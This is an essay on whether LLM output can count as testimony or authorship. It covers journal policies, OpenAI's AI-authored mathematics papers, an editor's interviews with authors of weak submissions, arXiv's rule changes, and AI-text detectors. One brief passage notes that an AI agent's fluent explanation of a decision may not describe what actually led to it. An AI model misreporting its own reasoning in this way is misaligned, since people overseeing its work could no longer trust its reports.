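An LLM is very different from a thermometer. It produces sentences, answers follow-up questions, and gets most of its information from things people once told one another. An encyclopedia may be a better comparison. It has no intentions either, but someone who looks up a mountain's height in it is taking somebody's word, because a person wrote the entry, an editor approved it, and the publisher sells the book under its own name and can print a correction.

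The comparison fails because nobody at the company that made the LLM acts as an editor and reads each answer before the user sees it. The wording may well be new, so that nobody has written it before either. At most the company vouches for the system in general, just as a thermometer manufacturer promises accuracy to a tenth of a degree without knowing anyone's temperature.

Suppose a minister announces, in a speech written entirely by an aide, that hospital waiting lists have fallen. If the lists have grown, the minister has misled the public. The aide may have misled the minister, but he has told the public nothing. One person can write the words while another vouches for them. Likewise, when someone publishes an LLM's draft under her own name, the draft becomes her testimony, and it is careless testimony if she didn't check it.

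An answer straight from a chatbot looks like testimony but is closer to an instrument reading. The same answer becomes testimony when a person adopts it. DuVall reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He argues that an LLM can be a credible expert under the right conditions but not a credible testifier in the ordinary sense, so nobody is justified in believing something merely because an LLM's output states it.

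### The objection that nobody is behind the words

*LLM-generated text is not testimony*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that people should not share LLM text as though someone had written it.

1. Readers want more from a text than its sentences. They want to know what the writer thinks, how she came to think it and how she would answer questions.
2. Someone who publishes a claim asserts it, which means staking some of her reputation on it and letting others question her.
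3. LLM text, as of 2025, has no mind behind it that could answer questions, continue the investigation or lose a reputation.
4. So LLM text cannot do the job that readers count on a person's writing to do, and sharing it as someone's writing misleads them.

In one of the essay's examples, David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. But Carol and Bob each got their story from Eve. If people keep track of who told whom, David can find out that he has one witness instead of two, and Alice can challenge Eve. David could not find this out from an LLM's paragraph that blended all three accounts and named no sources. The essay warns that such text makes unsourced claims look like a consensus.

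How much of this matters depends on the text. If a friend recommends a school for your child, you want to know what she saw there and what she cares about. The councillor wants to know whether the bridge will hold, and would rather have a reliable figure than access to the engineer's mind. A reader of a Lean proof can know that the theorem is true without access to anyone's mind. The third premise is also somewhat less true than it was, because agents now run experiments, revise their conclusions and answer questions about their work. But an agent's fluent explanation of why it rejected an estimate may not describe what led to the rejection.

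One commenter on the essay compared LLMs to players in a live role-playing game who once solved a real logic puzzle while staying in character. Their reasoning was sound even though the characters believed nothing. The essay's author doubts that current LLMs could match such players. Even if they could, that would only show that text can be right without a sincere speaker, and still nobody would have vouched for it.

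The essay also argues against posting LLM text. If the text contains something surprising and you haven't investigated it, you don't know enough to share it. If you have investigated it, you could write something better yourself. If it contains nothing surprising, there is no reason to post it. The claim that you could write something better yourself seems too strong. Bradford reports in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that Yi Bu and Yongyuan He, two researchers at Peking University, found more text that was probably AI-generated in papers from countries where English is not the main language. A researcher who has spent two years on an experiment may know it thoroughly and still describe it less clearly in English than a model would. The essay concedes that its objection weakens as a person changes more of the text. But someone who reads a draft closely, prepared to rewrite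 any of it, has done much of what readers expect of an author, even if she changes little.

The essay adds that even if LLMs turned out to have minds, their text would not be the testimony of the person who posted it. That seems right, unless the person has made the claims her own by checking them.

### Whether LLM output is bullshit

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it makes the right impression.

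Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied this to LLMs in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They argue that an LLM produces likely text without concern for whether it is true, and that anything produced without concern for the truth is bullshit, so an LLM's output is bullshit even when it happens to be correct. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, in which the speaker also tries to mislead people about what he is doing. The soft version is easier to defend because it doesn't require the model to have intentions. Mizrahi adds the premise that bullshit does not deserve the deference people give to an authority, and concludes that if LLMs are bullshit machines, nobody should treat them as authorities.

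The second premise is too broad. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but its readings are not bullshit. Indifference to the truth is bad in a person because he ought to care and because his statements are more likely to be false. Only the second reason applies to a machine, and only if nothing else connects its output to the facts. A thermometer's readings are connected to the temperature because heat makes the liquid expand. In an LLM, the connection is loose when training rewards only likely text, closer when it rewards programs that run, and probably looser again when it rewards whatever users like to hear. Rico Hauswald, whose view Mizrahi opposes, thinks a user may defer to an LLM if its outputs are reliably related to the truth. If he is right, the charge of bullshit becomes a question about error rates, as Pritchard's charge of indifference largely did.

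The word "bullshit" fits some users better than it fits the software. An author who submits a draft he hasn't read, and signs a form saying he stands by it, doesn't care whether it is true, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by the word.

Mizrahi's second argument, which doesn't depend on the idea of bullshit, is that LLMs are not authorities because an authority must be able to take responsibility and answer for what it says, and LLMs can't. But historians defer to the logbooks of sea captains who died 200 years ago and can no longer answer for them. Mizrahi could reply that the captain was answerable when he wrote the log, which gave him a reason to record the wind correctly. That is a good reply, but it implies that responsibility is valuable because it leads to care. A reader could then accept other evidence of accuracy, such as a long series of tests on similar questions, even if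 no one can be held responsible for the answer.

### Koskinen and the missing link in the chain

Inkeri Koskinen's *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024) is more about researchers than readers. It starts from the kind of dependence Hardwig found among the 99 physicists.

1. In most modern research, each member of a team depends on parts of the work that she cannot assess for herself.
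2. This is acceptable only if she can trust whoever did those parts, and merely relying on them is not enough.
3. Only someone who can be held to account is a proper object of trust.
4. Some AI tools are opaque in a way no human could overcome, so nobody can fully answer for how they reached a result, and the tools cannot answer for themselves.
5. So research that uses such tools depends on something that nobody can properly trust, and the usual account of why scientists may depend on one another does not cover it.

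Koskinen's conclusion is that philosophers have no satisfactory account of AI-based science. She doesn't claim that its results are false.

A physicist could start by disputing the argument's second premise. Scientists already use commercial instruments whose inner workings they couldn't describe. They can answer for the decision to use the instrument, its calibration and the tests they ran on known samples. Durán and Formanek's case for believing opaque simulations could support the same answer for AI. Someone on the team would say, "I tested this model on 500 photographs we had already classified by hand, and here are its errors." Her colleagues can trust her report of that test, even though nobody can explain any one of the model's answers.

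This is a good answer where such tests exist. But if a team uses a model to find a new kind of particle track in photographs, there may be no classified examples to test it on, and the person responsible can say only that the model did well on other tasks. An instrument maker can often use theory to explain why a sensor that works at 20 degrees will also work at 30. Nobody can yet give that kind of explanation for an LLM. Koskinen's problem is therefore most serious for new kinds of result that nobody can check afterwards, and it hardly affects formal proofs, which the kernel can check.

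### Why journals refuse AI authors

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, journals had to take a position on whether an AI could be an author. Mind Matters (2023) cited a report in *Nature* that the chatbot had been listed as an author on at least four articles. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* objected that authors are accountable for their work, and that an LLM cannot sensibly be held accountable.

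Most medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). It expects an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for all of it, which includes making sure that any question about its accuracy is investigated. An LLM may do much of the first two, but it cannot agree to anything in the sense the committee intends. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors, adds that an AI tool is not a legal person, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. The five largest academic publishers have similar policies. *Project Rachel* (2025) criticizes these rules for allowing an AI system to assist but not to be an author, even if it does 99% of the work.

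*Silicone Coauthors* distinguishes two senses of "accountable", being able to explain and defend a paper and accepting the consequences if it is wrong. An AI system can often defend its part of a paper fairly well, and some fields ask no more than that of each human co-author. But it cannot lose a job, a grant or a reputation. Journals want both kinds of accountability, so they still have a reason to refuse AI co-authors, even though AI systems have become much better at explaining and defending their work.

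ICLR's policy for its 2026 conference allows authors to use LLMs but requires them to disclose it. The policy holds authors responsible for whatever the LLMs produce, much as the public holds ministers responsible for the speeches they give, even when an aide wrote them.

### When the model is the only author

All of this assumes that some person did enough of the work to be its author. In February 2026, four physicists posted a paper written with a great deal of help from ChatGPT 5.2. They could still answer for the physics, but they listed a fifth author, OpenAI employee Kevin Weil, "on behalf of" the model, as Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett recount in *What does generative AI mean for science?*.

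OpenAI then stopped naming people at all. When it released its ten results in August, it wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how the result came about. It said it took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Prothom Alo, a Bangladeshi newspaper summarising an article in *Science*, reports that the October manuscripts list the AI as sole author and that OpenAI claims no academic credit for them.

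Under journal rules, the names on a paper show who did the work and who will answer for it. Usually these are the same people. A human name on OpenAI's proofs would be useful for showing who will answer for them, but it would misstate who did the work. OpenAI could publish the proofs without a human name because it used its own website and a public repository. The journals of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) would not have allowed that. *Quick clarification on authorship*, a post on the blog *Silicon Reckoner*, quotes the ACM's rule that every author must be "an identifiable human being" who takes full responsibility for the content.

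The post defends the Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians that both credit and responsibility should stay with humans. It quotes one of the declaration's authors, who thought it "extremely political" of OpenAI to claim all of the responsibility and none of the credit. Another post on the same blog, *mathematics is not rational really*, reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers has not signed the declaration, partly because he thinks an AI that finds and solves its own problems could deserve authorship. As a compromise, a reader of the first post suggested that an AI could be a co-author without responsibility, since the human authors already answer for the whole paper. That would make attribution more honest when people have worked with a model, but it doesn't help when there is no human author.

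### Certifying authors and sponsors

Several people have proposed ways for a human to take responsibility for an AI's work. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, takes the strictest position of those quoted by Prothom Alo. He thinks people cannot morally take responsibility for something they do not understand, so if nobody understands what an AI has done, nobody should publish it. Brian Earp, a bioethicist at the National University of Singapore, suggests changing the idea of authorship so that at least one human could act as a certifying author, who checks and confirms the final results.

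Resnik's principle is appealing, but it depends on what the person is taking responsibility for. The five physicists who checked the formal statement of OpenAI's Yang–Mills result can answer for the claim that it matches the problem, because they read it and know the subject, but not for the written proof, which they don't claim to fully understand. A certifying author could likewise give readers much more information than a plain signature does by saying exactly what she had checked, for instance the formal statement but not the explanation, or the data but not the literature review.

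People are already sometimes credited as authors without writing the text. In *Authorship without writing* (2025), Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues compare a researcher who uses an LLM, under certain conditions, to the senior author of a laboratory paper. They argue that if a senior author can qualify as an author without drafting anything, so can the researcher, unless the criteria need to change. In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Robert Pennock similarly describes scientific authorship as less a matter of writing a paper than of authorising it. But a senior author usually has junior colleagues who can explain what they did, while a researcher who relied on an LLM may have nobody to ask.

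In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that philosophy journals exist mainly to spread excellent work, so an excellent paper by an AI deserves serious consideration. They imagine Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written a brilliant philosophy paper in his sleep. He says so in his cover letter, and the referees approve the paper. They expect most readers to agree that the journal should publish it.

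Under their Sponsorship Model, at least one person must sponsor each AI paper. Suppose two logicians, Laura and Bill, ask an AI to survey a large literature. They review the manuscript, check its citations, and submit it openly as AI work that they vouch for. The journal then referees it as usual. To limit the number of AI papers, a journal could cap how many it accepts each year, allow each philosopher to sponsor one a year, require three sponsors, or bar sponsors from submitting their own work to it for a year. The last rule is clever because few people would give up a year of submissions to that journal for a paper they hadn't read.

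Bob's case works because referees can judge a philosophical argument from the page. If he had woken up with a report of a drug trial, referees couldn't see whether anyone gave the patients the drug, and Bob couldn't vouch for that. So sponsorship suits arguments, proofs and surveys of published work. For reports of experiments or interviews, somebody has to be able to say that they took place.

### An editor asks authors about their own papers

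These proposals all assume that a person who signs has done some checking. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), tried to find out whether this was true. The journal's editors had good reason to wonder, because submissions had tripled in a year and single-author submissions had risen thirteenfold. They were rejecting about 53% of papers without sending them to reviewers, up from about 6% in 2023.

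机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that over two weeks Shah picked ten papers due for rejection without review and invited their authors to talk to him first. One author withdrew the paper, one was too busy, and one booked a call but did not turn up. Shah asked the other seven about the problem they were studying, their notation and their claimed results, and then about technical details.

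| What happened | Papers |
|---|---|
| The author answered everything | 1 |
| The author could explain the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| The author could not answer basic questions | 3 |
| No interview took place | 3 |

All three papers in the third row had a single author. Two of those authors seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the other could not find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. Two authors who had failed basic questions later emailed answers, which the detection tool Pangram classified as 100% AI-generated. In another interview, an author explaining his analysis unwittingly described p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

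Shah rejected all ten papers. The author who answered everything admitted a serious error in one of the main claims, and Shah invited a corrected version. Understanding a paper evidently doesn't make it right, but this author could recognise the mistake and presumably fix it. The authors who didn't know what their papers claimed could not have done that.

The trial doesn't show how common such authors are in the rest of the journal. Shah informally chose only ten papers, all from the pile that editors already thought weak. Even for papers like these, three failures in seven interviews would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 80%. We don't know what the three missing authors could have answered. The trial also doesn't show that AI wrote the papers, since a person can buy or copy a paper. 机器之心 notes that Shah used an LLM himself to get through the reading, and that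 he objects to authors who can't answer for their work, whether or not they used AI.

What the interviews do show is that a human name can be on a paper although nobody who signed it could defend it. The name works as a guarantee only if the author has checked the work or has good reason to. A little arithmetic shows how weak the second can be. Suppose checking a paper properly takes c hours, the chance of a serious error is p, the chance that someone exposes the error is q, and exposure would cost the author the equivalent of L hours of work. An author who cares only about herself will check if

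c < p × q × L

Suppose an author checks her work only if she fears disgrace enough. Checking would take 20 hours, there is a 20% chance of an error, and disgrace would be as bad for her as losing 1,000 hours. If 5% of errors are discovered, checking saves her an expected 10 hours, so she won't do it. If 20% are discovered, it saves her 40 hours, so she will. An honest author checks in either case, which is why trusting an author is different from relying on her fear of being caught.

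Some institutions have tried to raise these figures. The preprint server arXiv now increases L by banning all of a paper's authors for a year if there is clear evidence that they did not check an LLM's output, such as invented references. The NeurIPS organisers asked for evidence that people had been substantially involved in 123 position papers submitted in 2026, and papers without it risked rejection. Disclosure rules alone seem to do little. Bradford reports that in Bu and He's study of more than a million papers, most of those with signs of AI use did not mention it, whatever the journal's policy.

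Shah's interviews took him 20 to 25 hours, so no journal could do this for every paper. He and three colleagues have proposed an automated version called greCAPTCHA, in which software writes questions about a paper and the author answers them under supervision. 机器之心 reports that in a test with 31 researchers, someone answering about their own paper would outscore someone answering about an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time (an AUC of 0.90). One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper to him from beginning to end beforehand, but he still scored only 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on his own.

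The lowest error rate was still about 20%, which the news report takes to mean that the test might fail one genuine author in five. At that rate, if 1,000 authors took it and 100 did not know their own papers, 180 of the 900 genuine authors would fail. Even if all 100 of the others failed too, nearly two thirds of those who failed would be genuine. Some participants also pointed out that their co-authors had done the parts they were asked about, and most of Hardwig's 99 physicists would have had the same complaint. A journal could reasonably treat a low score as a reason to talk to an author, but not to reject the paper.

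### Could a company answer for its model?

If no individual did the work, perhaps the company that ran the model can vouch for it. A company is a legal person. It can sign contracts, pay damages and lose customers, and it will usually still exist after the employees who made a mistake have left. *Authorship in the AI Age*, a post on a computer science blog, compares a company's name on a mathematical paper to that of the ATLAS Collaboration, the large group of physicists who publish together about one of CERN's detectors. But ATLAS papers also list the individual physicists, so a reader with questions can find someone who worked on the detector.

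OpenAI has done reasonably well at correcting its October manuscripts. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it has withdrawn three, revised others, promised quick fixes and said it will keep the earlier versions public. Readers can therefore see what changed.

Whether OpenAI can explain the papers is less clear. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families of results. If a mathematician asks why a step on page 90 works, an employee may have to ask the model, which gives her more output to check. That may be enough if the explanation leads to an argument she can follow herself. But OpenAI's promise to take responsibility doesn't mean that anyone at the company has understood that step.

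*Silicone Coauthors* points out that OpenAI's terms of use excluded responsibility for the consequences of what its models produce. The company's public statement about the mathematics is more generous, but it is not a promise to pay a researcher who wastes a year on a false lemma. The company also has a reputation at stake. Information Age suggests that the results could help it before a planned stock market launch, so it stands to gain even without academic credit, and a scandal over false proofs would presumably hurt it. One commenter on *Quick clarification on authorship* proposed that whoever takes credit for good results should also accept liability for bad ones. By that standard, a company that advertises its model's discoveries should accept more than a duty to post corrections.

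Responsibility of this kind makes sense for work that the company chose, prepared and published, but much less sense for a public chatbot's answers to strangers, which nobody at the company has seen. *Authorship in the AI Age* suggests that a model becomes a tool once the company releases it, so a researcher who uses it to solve a problem should disclose this but need not name the company as an author. The company would then answer for defects in the tool, and the researcher for what she published with it. If the councillor asked a chatbot about the bridge and acted on the reply without showing it to anyone, she would have to answer for the decision herself.

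## Authorship as evidence of quality

A reader often decides whether to open a paper by looking at the author's name, before she asks who is accountable for it. She might spend an evening on a difficult article by a philosopher she admires, but give up on the same article after a page if it came from a stranger. Some readers now stop as soon as they suspect that AI wrote the text. Willison (2026) quotes the investor Paul Graham, who says he has never knowingly finished an email that a person signed and an AI wrote.

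The genetic fallacy is accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from. An argument has the same premises and gaps whether an LLM or a professor wrote it, so once a reader has finished assessing it, rejecting it because of its source is irrational. But this doesn't help her choose among 40 papers she hasn't read.

### Evidence about evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but he still thinks philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous quoted his reasons at length in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* in July 2026.

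Like Hardwig, Schwitzgebel starts from the fact that even specialists can't assess everything themselves. Readers therefore need evidence about how good the evidence in a text is likely to be. Publication in a demanding journal provides this. He thinks expert authorship does too, because human experts think better than LLMs and choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. So a reader has more reason to spend time on a text if she knows an expert wrote it.

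Schwitzgebel thinks that approving a paper written by an LLM is very different from writing it, even for an expert. A word that is nearly right is easy to accept once it is on the page, and the expert may never notice that she would have chosen another. If so, the signatures of the sponsors and certifying authors that some philosophers have proposed would be weaker evidence of quality than they appear. He does not object to every use of LLMs in philosophy.

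Schwitzgebel says his argument holds even if the expert and the LLM produced the same text, though he doesn't believe they would. Suppose half of the expert's papers are worth reading but only a tenth of the LLM's, and a reader who skims a paper is four times as likely to like it if it is worth reading. When she likes one, she should put the chance that it is worth reading at 80% if the expert wrote it and 31% if the LLM did. She therefore commits no fallacy by taking the source into account.

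Now suppose she has both papers and sees that they are identical. She can't keep both figures, because the same argument can't be better in one file than in the other. The expert's decision to write those words is evidence about the words, so it counts just as much in favour of the LLM's copy. Authorship helps her estimate the quality of an argument she hasn't finished assessing, but it is no part of that quality. (Reports of research are different, because they also depend on somebody having done the work.)

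Many journals give up some of this evidence by hiding authors' names from referees, who may be too kind to famous authors. A journal could keep the names hidden and still require that a person wrote the paper. The philosopher Eli Alshanetsky objected in the comments that nobody could verify that. An editor can confirm plagiarism by finding the copied text, but an AI-written paper has no such original. Journals would have to rely on authors' promises and on what sounds human to a referee. That would favour people whose word the editors already trust, which anonymous review is supposed to prevent.

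Referees already face this problem. Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) relays a professor's question about how often referees and editors disagree over submissions suspected of being AI-written. One respondent suggested that referees who believe AI wrote a paper could reject it without comments, since the "author" would only feed the comments back into the model to generate the next version.

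Once a journal has accepted a paper, the author's identity matters less, but it still matters. Dale Miller commented that publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence of quality that it is no longer so important whether a human wrote the paper. If the journal accepts good papers 12 times as often as bad ones, the expert's accepted paper has a 92% chance of being worth reading, and the LLM's has a 57% chance. Another commenter also thought authorship still matters after acceptance, because quality varies dramatically even at top journals and the author has usually thought about the topic far more than any referee.

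Miller's better example compares two published papers, one written by an AI and the other by a person he knew nothing about. He wasn't sure he should prefer the person's. Schwitzgebel's argument hardly applies here, because it depends on the author being an expert, and many human authors are not.

His claim that experts think better than LLMs could also become false in one field after another. If a system's papers turned out to be good more often than an unknown researcher's, then by the same reasoning, readers should open the system's papers first. One commenter said in July that a computer's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis was not worth reading. By October, mathematicians were working through OpenAI's manuscripts, which claim a large step towards a proof. Philosophy may change more slowly, since few of its answers can be checked well enough to give a system a track record.

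### Why polish used to mean something

Readers who didn't know the author could still judge the work by its prose. Careful writing took time, but less for someone who had already thought the problem through. Someone who hadn't would keep stopping to work out what she meant, and might give up. A signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality than for people who lack it.

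Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 papers are good, and that 80% of the good papers and 20% of the bad ones are polished. Now suppose that AI makes papers easy to polish, and those shares rise to 95% and 90%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers with polished prose | 240 | 285 |
| Bad papers with polished prose | 140 | 630 |
| Chance that a polished paper is good | 63% | 31% |

A polished paper now has a 31% chance of being good, and 30% of all the papers are good, so polish is almost no evidence of quality. An editor who reads only polished papers used to read 380 to find 240 good ones, and now reads 915 to find 285. If easier writing also brings in 500 extra bad papers, polished at the same rate as the other bad ones, the chance that a polished paper is good falls to 21%.

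The change also benefits some good papers. A hasty editor would have thrown out the 60 that used to be rough. Now only 15 are rough, so she keeps 45 more, some of which may come from researchers who know their subject well but write in a second language.

An author's effort also used to give readers a reason to persist with difficult passages. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument noticed that he had always assumed difficult writing would turn out to make sense, but no longer assumes this when an LLM wrote it. Readers have the same problem with an unreadable 100-page proof from OpenAI.

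### What happened to the signal

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for this change in 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They identified LLM use by comparing the words in each abstract with word patterns from abstracts written before ChatGPT and from GPT-3.5's rewrites of those same abstracts. They measured the writing's complexity by word and sentence length, and used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference as a rough sign of quality.

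More complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without signs of LLM use, but a worse chance in LLM-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. A correlation doesn't prove cause, and long words are a crude measure of good writing. Papers posted in 2024 also had only a few months to get published. But the conference scores don't depend on that delay, and the reversal also held for promotional language.

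In my table, polish only stops being informative. A reversal, where polish becomes a sign of lower quality, could happen if weaker authors leave more of the work to the model. Suppose that among LLM-assisted papers, 70% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones have elaborate prose. A paper with elaborate prose then has a 25% chance of being good, so the prose counts slightly against it.

The data also predate much better models, and what counts as elaborate writing is changing. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was greatest among scholars working where English is not the native language.

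Kusumegi and colleagues also estimate that, after adopting LLMs, authors produced 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The increases ranged from 24% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia. These figures are less reliable than the finding about prose. The study dates adoption from an author's first flagged abstract, and authors are more likely to be flagged in months when they post more papers. Contaldi (2026) describes a critique by Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, who found that this rule produces an apparent rise in output even with placebo adoption dates.

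### More papers, and more of them written by AI

Contaldi counted submissions to arXiv instead of using detectors. Outside computer science, submissions grew by about 8% a year from 2022 to late 2025, much as they had for decades. That doesn't rule out a productivity gain from chatbots, because if a tenth of authors wrote a third more papers, the total would rise by only about 3%.

The change came between December 2025 and February 2026, soon after companies released models that could work on their own for long periods. From then until September 2026, arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their trend. In September 2026, arXiv received a record 40,363 papers. Mathematics papers not also listed under computer science rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

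The increase is largest where people can do the research at a desk. In the first nine months of 2026, submissions in theoretical particle physics grew by 22% on the year before, and in experimental particle physics by 11%. Single-author papers rose by 70% in mathematics, and by 44% in quantitative biology even though total submissions there fell. The timing and pattern of these changes fit the idea that researchers are using AI for work they once needed colleagues for, but don't prove it. Contaldi's counts also don't measure whether the extra papers are any good.

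Researchers who use detectors also find a steep rise in LLM use. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated LLM use in 1.12 million papers up to September 2024 and found less in mathematics than in computer science. Mathematicians have since begun to catch up. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in arXiv mathematics papers from August 2026, compared with almost none before 2023. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) puts the share at 19.2% for summaries of Japanese research grants in fiscal 2026.

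The submission counts and the detector results don't quite match. By Contaldi's count, mathematics submissions in August 2026 were 79% higher than a year earlier, so the increase made up about 44% of that month's papers. If AI had written every word of those extra papers, Huang and colleagues should have flagged far more than 23% of the prose. Their detector may miss some AI-written text, or many authors may be getting help from AI with the mathematics and writing it up themselves.

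### How archives have responded

arXiv has tightened its rules several times. It first stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. 404 Media quotes its explanation that AI had made papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. The rule may have been aimed at the wrong papers. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) estimates that LLMs contributed to 21.4% of computer science reviews and 14.0% of other papers, but there were about 12,000 reviews in 2025 and 141,000 other papers. At those rates, the other papers would include nearly eight times as many with LLM text.

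Since 21 January 2026, arXiv has required first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field. A university email address used to be enough, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Kusumegi and colleagues had warned that editors would turn to status once prose stopped being informative, and this rule roughly fits that warning. It may keep out fraud, but it also makes it harder for capable outsiders without contacts to submit.

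The one-year ban for unchecked LLM output followed in May. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* reports that after the ban, an author must get each paper accepted at a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. According to The Next Web, a section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal. These safeguards seem sensible, but the rule catches only careless people. An author can avoid a ban by deleting the invented references and the model's stray remarks, even if she reads none of the rest.

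Since 1 October, arXiv has limited each submitter to two new papers a month. This could restore some of the lost signal, because a person with ten drafts would have to pick the best two, but most of the growth in mathematics came from more people submitting. The limit could have affected at most 23.5% of September's mathematics papers, because the rest had no author with three or more papers that month. By 23 October, arXiv had already received 31,672 submissions, compared with 27,692 in all of October 2025.

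SocArXiv, a smaller archive for the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months from November 2025. Its director, Cohen (2026), says the pause was meant to relieve moderators and give them time to write a policy.

### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to ask authors to say specifically how they used AI. Contaldi, for example, states that Claude Opus 5.5 retrieved the data, ran the statistics, made the figures and wrote the first draft, while he chose the questions and reviewed the analysis. A statement like "We used AI tools" is less useful because it could mean all of that or only correcting punctuation.

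Few authors disclose anything. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) reports that a detector flagged 195 of 7,251 medical articles, and that only six of the 195 disclosed using an LLM for the writing. (Nine other articles disclosed it without being flagged, so the detector either missed some AI text or found too little to count.)

If readers like Graham stop at the first sign of AI, authors have an obvious reason to hide that they used it, since honesty would lose them readers. Disclosure would work better if readers didn't hold it against the author, but Schwitzgebel's argument gives them a reason to. I can't see how a journal could penalize disclosure heavily and still get authors to disclose honestly, unless it can catch the people who lie.

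### Detectors

Some detectors use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, since LLMs tend to choose likely words. Others learn from large collections of human and AI writing. Pangram Labs reports that Pangram 4, its commercial detector of the second type, catches more than 99% of AI text and wrongly flags 0.004% of human text.

Those figures come from Pangram's own evaluation, which left out mathematics. Huang and colleagues removed human-written passages from papers from 2019 to 2021, gave 15 LLMs the rest of each paper, and had them write replacements. With its usual settings, Pangram 4 detected only 32% of the proofs by leading models when given text extracted from a PDF, a process that loses much of the formatting of formulas. SnapJudge, which uses an image of the page instead, detected 92% of such proofs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

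Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% can be too high, depending on how an editor uses the result, because the rate applies to each passage. If a paper has 50 passages and errors are independent, an author who wrote every word has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag. An editor who treated a single flag as proof would therefore accuse about one honest author in 20. Contaldi also points out that detectors go out of date as models change and authors adapt.

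A detector of this kind is meant to identify who wrote the words. Schwitzgebel would want to know that, because he thinks an expert's choice of words matters. Many editors care more about who thought of the argument. In August 2026 Pangram flagged a *Wall Street Journal* article by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as entirely AI-generated, and he replied, "Of course I used AI". The paper's editorial page editor defended him by saying the argument was his own.

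### A detector for ideas

In *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) recount the Druckenmiller case and present a detector for this second question. They took a million web documents that Pangram had labelled as human or AI writing, and assumed that the ideas in each came from the same source as the words. One LLM reduced each document to an outline of what each part did and said, and another paraphrased the outline to remove the original wording. The researchers then trained the detector to predict Pangram's label from the paraphrased outline alone.

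To test IdeaLens, the researchers had AI write documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 95% of the documents when the plan gave only a topic, but 7% when it gave a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92% of the documents written from full outlines. The researchers also asked 17 computer scientists to write 50 stories from outlines of AI stories, without seeing the originals. IdeaLens flagged 68% of these and Pangram flagged 8%. On ordinary documents, where the ideas and words had the same source, IdeaLens wrongly flagged 0.6% of those written by humans.

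The separation is impressive, but there are few stories, and the model gives a yes-or-no answer even when a person and an AI developed the ideas together. It also flagged Druckenmiller's article. Rajendhran and colleagues warn that the result is only a prediction and that nobody should use the tool by itself as proof.

The model tends to rate an idea as AI if the details would fit any similar subject, if the claims go beyond the evidence, or if the drawbacks are missing. It tends to rate an idea as human if the description includes a source that a reader could look up or an unsolved problem. These are differences in quality as much as in origin. The model may therefore mistake a person's vague ideas for AI, and an AI that learned to mention specific drawbacks might be rated as human. A reader who notices that a paper mentions no drawbacks has good reason to doubt it, even without knowing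 who wrote it.

### Records of the work

An author could instead document how she wrote the paper, for example by keeping her drafts, notes and conversations with an AI. Rajendhran and colleagues mention several projects that log the writing process, and note that Druckenmiller's editor offered no such evidence.

A log of drafts is harder to fake than a disclosure statement. Someone could retype an AI's draft by hand and add a few false starts, but that takes hours, so a log would restore some of the effort that polished prose used to take. An agent that could invent a convincing history of drafts would remove that effort. Honest authors would also have to let strangers see their worst ideas. And the editor who interviewed authors about their submissions found that hearing an author explain a paper is stronger evidence than a log showing she spent three weeks on it.

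### Could an AI system earn a reputation?

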